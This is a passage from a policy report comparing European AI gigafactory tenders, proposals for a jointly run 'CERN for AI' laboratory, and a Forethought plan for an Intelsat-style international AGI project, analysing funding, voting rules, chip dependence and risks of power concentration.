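If the public buys 8% of a site's hours, the consortium has to sell most of the other 92% to recover its investment. Few European customers are large enough to buy much of that time. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) found that only leading AI laboratories generate workloads on the scale gigafactories are meant to attract, and that Europe had one such laboratory, the French company Mistral. It recommended combining demand from many smaller customers, which fits the project's public purpose better, although such demand is harder to prove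 to a bank in advance.

EuroHPC's rules allow American cloud companies to become "anchor customers" that rent large blocks of capacity, run their own services on it and resell them. Those services don't have to meet the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site, but the site must screen the final users. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the companies most able to make the sites profitable are the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce.

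KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI association, asked EuroHPC in March to reject consortia in which non-European cloud providers held a dominant position. The final rules partly meet this request. European owners must control the company that leads each consortium, and bidders must plan to widen their customer base over time. But a cloud provider could still use much of a gigafactory's capacity without owning it.

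The scoring system also pressures bidders to satisfy investors. Across its two stages, financial feasibility counts for 20% of the final score and the price of the public's computing hours for 25%. Technological independence and the benefit to Europe's AI companies, researchers and public services together count for 10%.

There is a good argument for this emphasis, because a bankrupt gigafactory would serve nobody. The public's computing hours are also bought under contract, so the operator cannot simply sell them to a richer customer. The timing of those hours is less protected. A team training a large model needs thousands of chips at once, but the consortium only has to provide such a block on a "best-efforts basis". A public project that has been allotted enough hours could still have to wait for a commercial customer to finish.

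Governments also take a risk on prices. Bidders quote an hourly price for each type of chip for the whole contract, which gives investors predictable income but could leave the public overpaying if rental prices fall. Prices for the expansion phase will partly follow the market. Under EuroHPC's formula, if market prices halve and there is no inflation, the public's price per unit of performance falls by 40%.

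### Dependence on American chips

The tender rules give performance scores for 11 AI chips, all American designs: eight from Nvidia, two from AMD and one from Google. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders obtain chips. Bidders should plan for European-controlled software within four years of a centre's opening, but European chips are optional. Making them compulsory would probably have left EuroHPC without a competitive bid.

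Because the sites are in Europe and under European operators, the US government could not switch off an installed chip as easily as Anthropic switched off Fable 5. But, as in India, it could block new chips, and most of a gigafactory's chips are due to arrive during the expansion. The ready-to-use AI services that make up 40% to 50% of the public's initial hours are more exposed, because they may include commercial models that an American company or the Commerce Department could withdraw overnight. A gigafactory could keep running open-weight models on the chips it already had.

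### What smaller countries get

A smaller country can get access without hosting a site by joining a multi-country bid, as Estonia and Latvia may do with Finland, or by buying computing time elsewhere. Its share depends on what it pays. At the assumed price of €2.90 per GPU-hour, a country that spent €5 million at a large site would get 1.7 million GPU-hours, or 39 chips running for five years. That would be useful to a university but too little for a sizeable national language model.

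Researchers and companies in a participating country can also apply for the EU's share of computing hours. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking has created 13 AI Factory Antennas, local support centres that give users remote access to a linked AI Factory in another country (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Hosting an Antenna is a cheaper way to join the network than building a supercomputer.

The EU's computing hours are worth far more to a small country than any computing time it could afford alone. In the example, the EU has 69 million hours at one site, 40 times what €5 million would buy. But the regulation guarantees no country a minimum share. The Governing Board must correct serious imbalances between types of users, but has no explicit duty to correct imbalances between countries. If EuroHPC awards the time mainly on the strength of proposals, experienced teams will have an advantage, as they do at NAIRR,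 and many of those teams are in countries that host a large machine.

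## A "CERN for AI" and joint laboratories of mid-sized countries

EuroHPC allocates computing time but does not train frontier models itself. Several groups of researchers want governments to go further and build models together in a laboratory they jointly control. This idea is usually called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border.

### How CERN works

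Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954. None of them could match American or Soviet physics on its own, and their best scientists were leaving for the United States. CERN had 23 member states by 2024, according to Chatham House, a London research institute. Estonia and Slovenia have joined since.

Each member sends two delegates to CERN's council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but has a single vote. Most questions need a simple majority, but appointing the director-general needs two-thirds of the members and admitting a new country needs all of them. Governments contribute roughly in proportion to national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the annual budget of just over a billion Swiss francs, but has the same vote as Estonia. The treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

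Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a European association of AI laboratories, list six features that they think made CERN succeed. A treaty established it. It takes only public money and is independent of companies, single governments and the European Commission. Scientists sit beside politicians on its council. Its funding is large and lasts for decades. It concentrates people and equipment in one place, and visiting scientists take what they learn back to their own countries.

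### The most detailed plan

The fullest design is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The proposed laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, train large models, build applications in fields such as energy and cybersecurity, and develop hardware. At least a quarter of its computing and staff spending would go to basic research, because projects with quick returns might otherwise crowd it out.

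The centre's earlier report, *CERN for AI*, estimates that the project would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, member governments and selected companies would provide most of the initial funding. The project would later raise money by licensing models, renting out spare computing power and attracting companies to sponsor particular programmes. Its yearly cost would be about nine times CERN's. If Germany paid a fifth, as it does at CERN, it would owe up to €2.3 billion a year, compared with the roughly €250 million it pays CERN. A contribution from the EU's own budget would reduce Germany's bill.

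The centre commissioned The Good Lobby, a nonprofit, to compare six existing legal models, including CERN's. The Good Lobby favoured a Joint Undertaking, the EU legal form that EuroHPC uses. The centre does not propose a treaty, which can take years. The main advantage of a Joint Undertaking is speed, since EuroHPC was operating 10 months after it was proposed.

EU auditors reported that EuroHPC also struggled to recruit and had only 36 staff in 2023. Its non-EU members have no vote on who gets to build the gigafactories. The centre wants Britain, Switzerland and Canada to be full founding members of the new laboratory, with votes, so lawmakers would have to write different voting rules for it.

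A Member Representative Board of politicians or officials, one from each country, would be at the top. It would hire and dismiss the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions about scaling up or releasing models. Voting power would depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might have a seat to break ties.

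Two boards of independent experts would advise. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish part of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would check safety and security. Companies could advise but not vote. Five directors would manage the laboratory's day-to-day work.

Unlike CERN, the centre would have no scientific delegates on its main board. Petropoulos and colleagues argue that AI is already political, and that a board of supposedly neutral experts would invite governments to influence it covertly. This is probably realistic, but it means that politicians, some with national companies to protect, would decide who gets a powerful model. The centre would limit this danger by keeping them out of decisions on individual programmes.

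Membership would have two tiers. Full members would pay substantially more and get a vote and access to sensitive work. Partial members could use cloud products and join research that raised no security concerns. Most programmes would run openly through universities and companies across Europe, but work that could help attackers would stay with in-house teams, often at a secure site. A country that passed on technology without permission could lose its vote, its access to sensitive work or, at worst, its membership.

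The laboratory would release models in one of three ways, depending on how dangerous they were:

- It would publish the weights of its early models for anyone to use.
- If publication became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified firms, which would pay for them and sell services built on them.
- For models that raised extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and sell access itself.

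Fewer people would hold a copy of the models as they became stronger. The last arrangement is close to how Anthropic and OpenAI operate now, but with governments instead of shareholders. Revenue would go back into research, and the board could pay any surplus to members. A hospital in a non-member country could download an early model or perhaps buy access to a later one, but its government would have no say in either.

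This only loosely resembles CERN on the six features that Hoos and Irgens list. It has no treaty, takes money from companies, has no scientists on its main board and has a three-year budget. But it does have a single main research site, with up to five separate computing centres, and would move researchers and ideas between countries.

### An Airbus, a containment laboratory and a club of "bridge powers"

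*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) favours the European aircraft maker as a model. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, starts from the risks of highly advanced AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", its term for countries with serious AI talent and computing power but not enough of either to stay at the frontier alone. A shorter version of the argument, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, appeared on the OECD's AI site with a note that the views are not the OECD's.

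| | Airbus for AI | CIGI joint laboratory | Bridge-power partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would join | Mid-sized countries such as Canada, Japan, France and Britain, each through a company or public laboratory | Countries willing to coordinate closely on AI safety | Founding bridge powers, with looser ties for research partners |
| What it would build | Shared base models and a single API | Highly advanced AI, under strict containment | General-purpose frontier models |
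| Who could use it | Anyone could use the base models, and each country would run its own adapted version | Probably vetted staff, if it follows its biosafety model | Members, probably under licence, unless the founders chose open release |

Tan and colleagues think that CERN-style research consortia have the wrong incentives for making a product and too little access to capital. Under their plan, each country would choose an organisation, such as Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada or the RIKEN institute in Japan. These organisations would jointly pre-train a model, the expensive first stage in which it learns from a huge body of data. Each would then adapt the model to its own language and run it in local data centres, much as national airlines fly Airbus planes.

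The proposal treats finding customers as a serious problem, since Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France in July 2025. It therefore calls for one brand and one API, with governments as early buyers. It also opposes permanent national quotas and calls for a plan to close the company if it fails.

Their first step would be for 10 people to spend three months building a trial product based on existing open models. The team would have 100,000 GPU-hours, worth about $150,000. A training run of 10^26 operations would need roughly 700 times as much computing time.

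The business model is the weak point. Tan and a co-author, writing in the Taipei Times (2025), propose making the base models freely available. An American cloud company could then sell them without having paid for the training. *Airbus for AI* concedes that open source is a way of producing software and "not a business model", and suggests that the national organisations could operate as public utilities. That could work, but taxpayers would probably bear much of the cost for a long time. Airbus itself began in the late 1960s and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. A new AI model takes months to build, so a late entrant gets more attempts than an aircraft maker, but its rivals' products also improve much faster.

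CIGI's laboratory would borrow its operating rules from Biosafety Level 4 facilities, where scientists handle the deadliest germs. An earlier CIGI paper, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues), considers a regime in which countries could develop and run very high-risk AI only in a joint laboratory. This would share control among governments but sharply narrow access. A company that wanted to use the strongest models would have less freedom than it has now, even if its own government helped to run the laboratory.

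Abecassis and colleagues make the best economic argument for training models jointly. On the OECD's site, they compare training a model to writing a book, and running it to printing copies. Ten countries could split the cost of one training run, and each could then run the model on its own chips as much as it needs. If members hold the weights, they are also well protected from being cut off, because their partners could refuse them the next model but could not easily disable the current one. Members would still depend on American chips, as the memo acknowledges.

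Some of their other evidence is weaker. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a German who has spent 15 years at Google in California and might not want to move back. They also point to DeepSeek of China and Mistral as companies that did well with less money. The memo describes those companies' models as "below but comparable to" the frontier, but the word "below" is missing from the text on the OECD's site.

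The supply of computing power is also smaller and arriving later than they expected. According to their memo, known clusters in October 2025 held 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States, and 1,079,000 in the United States. The memo relied on five European gigafactories having more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. EuroHPC's sites are due to be smaller and open later than that, and commercial customers will use most of their computing time.

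### How a frontier model differs from a physics result

CERN can publish its results routinely because its members have little reason to hide discoveries from one another. The Higgs boson, a particle CERN detected in 2012, cannot be sold or used in a cyberattack. A joint AI laboratory would have to decide whether to publish each new model, because a frontier model can earn billions of dollars in subscriptions and may be able to find weaknesses in a power company's software.

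CERN also has no commercial rivals. No company runs a competing collider or offers its physicists several times their salary. An AI laboratory would have to recruit against companies that can offer that much, which is why the Centre for Future Generations puts so much weight on freedom to set pay. CERN's equipment also lasts longer. Its largest accelerator took a decade to build and has been running since 2008. The centre puts the average life of an AI chip at four years, so a joint laboratory would be replacing its main machines soon after its first budget ran out.

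CERN did once produce something of enormous commercial value, the World Wide Web. Tim Berners-Lee invented it there in 1989 to help physicists share information, and CERN gave the software away in 1993. Everyone gained access, and American companies made much of the money. That would be a great success for someone who mainly wants wide access, but perhaps not for a finance minister who had put billions into a laboratory to make Europe more competitive.

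Chatham House discusses a joint laboratory that would concentrate on safety research, which fits the CERN analogy better. It would produce tests, auditing tools and datasets that companies have little incentive to supply. But its researchers would need access to the strongest models, and companies could refuse to give it, as Anthropic did in September 2026 with its latest model and Britain's AI Security Institute. Chatham House also worries that a separate institution would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can watch risks develop.

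### Has the Commission borrowed the name?

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN of AI. The Commission has since described its gigafactories and its programme for AI in science as "akin to" one. Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of playing with words. They say the gigafactories are a set of supercomputers, the science programme is largely a bundle of research grants, and neither resembles CERN.

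The main part of the science programme is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission started it as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from the EU's research fund. RAISE is a "virtual" institute that links existing centres and helps scientists in fields such as medicine and climate research get data, computing time and AI training. Its pilot budget is about 0.3% of what the Centre for Future Generations wants to see spent over three years.

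The complaint is fair, because RAISE has no treaty or central laboratory, and private consortia will run the gigafactories. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* makes a related criticism, that earlier proposals focused too narrowly on using AI in science and academia. Hoos and Irgens have an interest, since CAIRNE wants the institution built, and their test is strict enough to exclude the Centre's own plan. The Commission could reply that scientists need computing time now and that a treaty would take years. RAISE may well be useful to those scientists, but it doesn't give Europe a frontier model or give anyone a say over one.

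### The case for a treaty instead

Some campaigners for binding limits on AI think a "CERN for AI" is a distraction. They argue that the political will to enforce rules is missing and that more research will not create it. The laboratory that governments might realistically build would, in their view, be two or three generations behind the leading companies, so it would do little about the most dangerous models. A project that absorbed those companies during a pause in development could reduce the danger, but they think it has almost no chance of happening. They would rather governments first agree on "red lines" and then set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

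Chatham House suggests that a CERN-like body could complement treaties and standards bodies. An inspectorate would need experts on frontier models who do not work for the companies under inspection, and a joint laboratory could train them. Abecassis and colleagues add that countries with their own frontier model would have more influence over international rules. This argument is less convincing, because a government that had spent billions on a frontier laboratory would also have a new reason to resist limits on it.

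The objection also assumes that the laboratory's purpose is safety. Many supporters want it for access, and a treaty on dangerous uses would not have got Britain an exemption when the United States withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. But if catastrophe could come within a year or two, as some of these campaigners believe, a laboratory that takes three years to build would be too late to prevent it, and the officials negotiating its site and budget might be more useful elsewhere.

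### The budget beside company spending

At $1.15 to the euro, the top of the centre's range is about $40 billion over three years. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone is about $50 billion. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's compute spending would reach the laboratory's three-year total in one year.

€25 billion is still enough to train a serious model. Amazon's Indiana data centre cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the laboratory could buy about 575,000 H100-equivalents, or a third of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. In about seven weeks, they could perform the estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations used to train GPT-6 Astra. But the laboratory would have to build its data centres first, and frontier training runs would keep growing in the meantime. It would also need computing time for the many experiments that go into each finished model.

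Costs have risen since 2025, making the joint projects harder to fund. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026. This is close to the cost of GPT-6 Astra's training run, which would be about $1.3 billion at $2 per H100-hour. They also projected that the leading computing cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. The Indiana site has already cost $35 billion, although that figure includes buildings and power equipment, which their projections exclude.

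In *The Moonshot*, Leicht points out that even companies close to the frontier are struggling, and that xAI has been renting computing power to Anthropic. Leicht still argues that a country that wants real independence has to compete using methods already known to work, whereas Abecassis and colleagues would save money by betting on new ones. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* rejects competing on size and recommends that countries such as Britain and Canada cooperate on putting AI to use. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise concludes that mid-sized countries cannot match the United States or China across the whole supply chain.

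DeepSeek's record suggests that a laboratory with a smaller budget can get close to the frontier, but not that it can take the lead. A model close to the frontier is good enough for translation, office work and most public services, but it may not be for cyber defence, where an attacker with a slightly better model can find a flaw that the defender's model missed.

### What governments have committed

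None of the four proposals names a government that has pledged money to it. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) reports discussions with policymakers and national laboratories, and says a team is working on the first steps. The €20 billion that Abecassis and colleagues cite as an EU commitment is for computing centres, not a joint laboratory.

Canada and Germany have signed a joint declaration of intent and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good*. These steps show political interest, but a declaration of intent does not fund a laboratory. Canada's position is also unsettled. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026) relayed a report in June that Prime Minister Mark Carney had agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition. The closest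 thing to public support for a jointly built European frontier model is the free computing time that EuroHPC may award to developers of open models.

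## An international AGI project modelled on Intelsat

One proposal would have the United States and other countries build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together, with the United States holding just over half of the votes. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work at least as well as people. The project's rules would be based on those of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Plans for joint laboratories of mid-sized countries, by contrast, mostly assume that those countries cannot rely on American models.

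### How Intelsat worked

The United States could have built that network alone. It was well ahead in communications satellites by the early 1960s, and AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service, told regulators in 1960 that it planned a global system. But AT&T's satellites would have needed expensive ground stations, and the company had little reason to serve poor countries, since most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe. President Kennedy's government wanted worldwide coverage, partly to win over countries that might otherwise side with the Soviet Union. In 1962, Congress authorized the creation of COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its 15-member board, to build a system with other countries.

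The US government made this commitment under little foreign pressure and without a serious plan for sharing, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. American negotiators kept the United Nations and poorer countries out of the talks because they expected them to demand one vote per country. The founding agreement opened for signature in August 1964, two years after Congress acted.

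Each member's share depended on its expected use of the satellites, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Each member paid that share of the construction cost, owned that share of the satellites and cast that share of the votes. The agreement put the cost at $200 million, so Britain, with 8.4%, owed $16.8 million. Members also paid for the capacity they used, and part of those charges went back to the owners as a return on their investment. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the equipment.

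Forethought's figures for the American share of the votes, 60.1% initially and never below 50.5%, are inconsistent. Later members could take up to 17% of the votes between them, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, which would have cut 60.1% to 49.9%. The initial American share is 61.0% in both the treaty text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), and a law journal note, *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965). With that figure, the 19 original shares add up to exactly 100%, and the American minimum is 50.6%, enough for the United States to win any ordinary vote alone.

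In Intelsat, the United States needed other members' support on 14 kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and the price of using the system. To pass, a proposal needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member had. The United States started with 61 votes, so a proposal needed 73.5. The other members had only 39 votes in total, so they could not pass a proposal without the United States, which itself needed allies holding at least 12.5 votes.

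If members had not agreed on certain budgets, contracts or launches after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 votes, exactly the number that Canada, Australia and Japan held together. The European members, acting as a bloc, could therefore delay an American launch plan for two months but could not stop it if those three countries supported it. They could block a price indefinitely, because the lower margin did not apply to prices. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

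Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts free of charge, but only for Intelsat's satellites. The agreement also excluded rockets, which the United States wanted to keep to itself because they could carry nuclear warheads. Europe had no rocket that could put large communications satellites into high orbit until Ariane first flew in 1979, so a European country that wanted a rival network of such satellites had to ask the United States to launch it.

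Intelsat had satellites over all three major oceans by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The founding agreement was temporary, and the permanent one that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. COMSAT gave up management by 1979. The permanent treaty's preamble kept the principle that satellite communication should be available "on a global and non-discriminatory basis" (United Nations, 1981). Regional satellite systems and undersea fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and the end of the Cold War removed a political reason for the United States to support it. Its owners privatised it in 2001.

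Intelsat widened both access and control, but access came first. Poor countries also benefited from its pricing rules. Intelsat had to charge all customers the same price for the same service, so when competition forced down prices in rich countries, it had to lower them elsewhere too.

### Forethought's version for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a proposal and a draft treaty in plain English. The author describes it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

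The project would have nine founders. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would not be a founder because its presence might keep China out. Either could join later.

Ownership would be divided as follows:

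- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for all countries "in good standing", half of it split equally and half by population
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals

The founders would invest in proportion to their shares. The project would then hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models. It would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. Eventually it would build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

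Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10^27 operations unless the project approved the training and could check that members were not giving the model the ability to automate AI research. GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26, falls just below that limit. If governments signed the draft today, every model with a published estimate could stay in use, but companies would need permission to train much larger ones.

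Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. That seems high for computing time alone, since GPT-6 Astra's run cost an estimated $1.3 billion, but it is more plausible as the cost of the data centres. At that price, the eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion between them, over four times the headline budget for Europe's gigafactories. If other countries received the reserved 10% free, the paying shareholders would have to cover another $100 billion.

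### Who could pass or block a decision

Under both the proposal and the draft treaty, ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to publish its weights, what values to train it to follow, and which countries are in good standing.

The United States and the eight other founders would together have 67% of the votes, just above two-thirds. If everyone else opposed them, losing even a founder with half a percent of the votes would leave them short of two-thirds. But the United States could instead get all of the 14.7 percentage points it needs beyond its own votes from countries that had bought shares.

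The United States might be able to pass a major decision alone, because companies and individuals can own shares but cannot vote. If they bought the entire 23%, there would be only 77 votes, and the United States would have 52 of them, or 67.5%, which would be enough.

The United States could also hold two-thirds of the votes on the first day. The 23% goes on sale in stages, so nobody would own it at first, and unsold shares presumably have no votes. The United States would keep its two-thirds until other countries had bought more than one of the 23 percentage points.

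Forethought does not make clear whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes. The answer affects how much help Washington would need:

| Who votes besides the nine founders | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries in good standing and countries that bought all 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Only countries that bought all 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
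| Only countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| No one | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In every case, the United States could block any major decision by itself. With all 100 votes in use, its opponents would need more than 33.3 of the other 48 to block one. The other founders and the countries in good standing would have only 25 between them, so they would also need votes from some buyers of the remaining shares.

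The proposal's other safeguard is therefore much more important. Major decisions would also need the consent of six of the nine founders (two-thirds), so the United States would have to persuade five others. Any four founders could block a decision, even though four with average shares would together own only 7.5% of the project. The four chip-supplying countries could do so, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

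The draft treaty leaves out this safeguard and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include amendments to the treaty. The United States might therefore be able to rewrite the whole agreement alone on the first day. The omission may be an oversight, since the proposal presents founders' consent as a meaningful limit on American power, but any government considering the draft would have to correct it.

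Intelsat's rule would also help, because it would require 12.5 more votes than the largest member has. The United States would then need allies whether or not companies bought the remaining shares. With 77 votes in use, those allies would need to hold half of the votes outside the United States.

Forethought's list of major decisions also omits two that required the larger majority at Intelsat: approving budgets and setting prices. The United States alone could therefore set the price of API access or decide how much computing power to reserve for paying customers. It is also unclear whether withdrawing a model counts as a decision about when to deploy it. If it does not, an American government could repeat the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without any ally's vote.

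### What countries outside the project would get

A country could qualify for benefits without joining if it accepted the limit on training, allowed others to verify its compliance, and refrained from cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it would receive cheap but restricted API access, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would be excluded from all AI-related trade.

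This is better than an ordinary customer's position in one respect, because a treaty would define the benefits. But the draft is weaker than the proposal on price. It would let countries buy access to models that the project chooses to open to them, but it doesn't promise that access will be cheap. The project would also decide who was in good standing, and under the draft's voting rules the United States could initially make that decision alone.

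For Vietnam, which can already use American models, the main gain would be money. If 190 countries qualified, Vietnam would own about 0.09% of the project. For every $100 billion of profit, it would receive roughly $88 million, or less than a dollar per person. That could become a useful sum if AGI did much of the world's work and profits reached many trillions of dollars, but a stake this small would not give Vietnam much influence even if its shares had votes.

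Vietnam might also lose the ability to buy frontier chips such as the H100, which Forethought's draft lists among the extra benefits of membership. If members enforced that distinction, a non-member in good standing could use the project's models but could no longer buy the chips to build good ones itself. India's public pool would face the same problem unless India bought shares.

### One developer or several

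The main argument for a single project is that competing developers have reasons to hurry. If a company thinks a rival is three months behind, it may cut its safety tests short to keep its lead. A project with no close rival could stop for several months while researchers investigated a problem. It could also delay dangerous military uses and develop helpful applications first. Forethought considers even a short monopoly valuable for these reasons.

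Forethought's plan might speed up AI development before slowing it down, though. Larger training runs are supposed to put the project clearly ahead, and Forethought accepts that they would bring AGI sooner. The project's monopoly would also be incomplete if China stayed out. Cutting China off from AI-related trade would give its government another reason to build a rival system, and the project would then have to choose between pausing and staying ahead.

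The other argument for sharing is that no single country should control AGI. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider an AGI that can improve itself quickly enough to become superintelligent while everyone else is still far behind. Whoever controls it might be able to automate most of the economy, build an army and prevent others from developing a competing system. The first AGI project would then have become a world government, even if no one intended it to.

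MacAskill and Hadshar use a simple calculation to show why several governments would be safer than one. They suppose that a democratic leader has a 20% chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If several leaders would have to cooperate to do it, and each decides independently, the chances multiply. With four leaders, the probability that all of them would try is 0.2^4, or 0.16%.

The calculation depends on how many leaders must agree. Under Forethought's rules, the United States makes ordinary decisions alone, so the chance for those decisions is still 20%. If founders' consent applied, six leaders would have to agree on a major decision, and the chance would be less than one in 10,000. Allied leaders are not independent, though, because they face similar political movements and a powerful American president could put pressure on several of them at once. The calculation is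 a good argument for requiring consent from more governments, but its tiny probabilities are not realistic estimates.

However, a single project would also give more power to anyone who took it over, because they would have no close competitors. At present, someone who took over one frontier company would still face others with models only a few months behind. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group controlling superhuman AI could use it to seize a country. It also suggests that the best route to ruling the world might be to take over the leading AI country first. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's essay, makes a related objection and suggests designing global institutions that can survive several failures at once.

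Forethought acknowledges that its plan is more centralised than regulated private companies, and lists abuse of power and less innovation among the possible drawbacks. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer governments to companies, since voters have at least some experience of controlling governments. They also expect a government to take over a private AGI project anyway, perhaps in a hurry and without its allies. If they are right, the alternative to a joint project is such a takeover, not competition between companies.

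*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November essay for Forethought's newsletter, gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. The essay's figures are personal judgements that combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and their ranges are wide.

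The ranking of the dangers is more useful than the total. National leaders are involved in more than half of the risk. The two routes the essay rates as most likely are an autocracy pulling ahead of democratic countries in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. That share is low mainly because the leader would have to get past a government with the means to step in.

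Forethought's project could reduce the danger from an autocracy by keeping the democracies ahead. Its effect on the second route depends on whether the allies can restrain the US government. If they can, an American president and the contractor could not act alone; otherwise, the project would put the president and the leading AI company in one organisation and remove their competitors. The low estimate for companies is not reassuring here, because it relies on a government that watches the company from outside, whereas in a joint project the government would be the company's main client.

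On these arguments, the case for a single project depends on how well it limits its largest member. If the project required its founders' consent and had some way to enforce that requirement, it could be safer than an American project. Otherwise, several competing companies under regulation look safer, although this would not end the race between developers.

### Why Washington might join

In 1964, the United States had a simple and attractive reason to share a worldwide satellite system. The system would be a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race, and imposing it on other countries would have made it much less valuable as propaganda. The United States has no such simple reason to share AGI. In June 2026, the administration turned down Britain's request for access to one company's models, so it would need a strong reason to give eight allies a say over all the most advanced ones.

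Forethought suggests several reasons the United States might join an international project. Allies could share the cost, supply talented researchers and guarantee the United States priority access to advanced chips. American scientists who would refuse to help their government dominate the world might be willing to work for an international project. The United States would also keep most of the power.

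Cost-sharing is the weakest of these reasons for now, because private investors are already paying for frontier models. It could become important if data centres grew too expensive for them. The supply of chips matters more. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers cannot get elsewhere, so the Netherlands has something the United States needs. Forethought lists more aggressive options, including a ban on American AI products, a threat to supply China instead, and cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres.

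Allied governments would struggle to carry out most of these threats. A Dutch export ban would hurt TSMC and its customers worldwide, and selling to China would damage the alliances that the smaller founders rely on for defence. A ban also would not disable the chips already in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

Forethought replies that governments would behave very differently if they thought AGI was near and feared losing all their power to the country that built it first. This is reasonable, but the allies' threats would be most believable shortly before AGI arrived, and by then the United States might already have enough chips to build it alone. Forethought itself thinks American leaders are more likely to treat AI as a very important technology, comparable to electricity, than to expect such a sudden change.

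The smaller founders therefore have a reason to organise early. In the 1960s, the Europeans negotiated with Washington as a bloc, which gave them more influence and sped up the talks. Forethought wants a group of democracies to form a similar bloc before approaching the United States. Their most persuasive offer would probably be a reliable supply of chips and chipmaking machines in return for votes and access, and they would have more to offer if Taiwan took part.

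### Would kill switches and divided keys bind the United States?

Signing a treaty would not stop the United States from taking over a data centre on its own soil, so Forethought proposes two physical safeguards that are not in the draft treaty. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The founders would also divide up the encrypted model weights, so that six governments would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

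Dividing a key is an established technique, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979. Software draws a random curve that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then gives each founder a different point on the curve. The curve can be chosen so that any six points determine its whole shape, while any five are consistent with every possible key. The United States and its four intelligence partners would therefore learn nothing about the key by combining their points, and would need a point from one more country to recover it.

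Encryption would protect a stored copy of the model, but a running model is harder to protect because the chip has to work with decrypted weights. Once six founders had approved a model and loaded it into an American data centre, someone with control of the building could try to copy it. Some chips can shield a running model from the people who operate the computer, but the founders would still be relying on American-designed hardware in a building that American forces could enter. The weights also have to be in usable form while the contractor trains them, so the project would need to protect them from the start of training.

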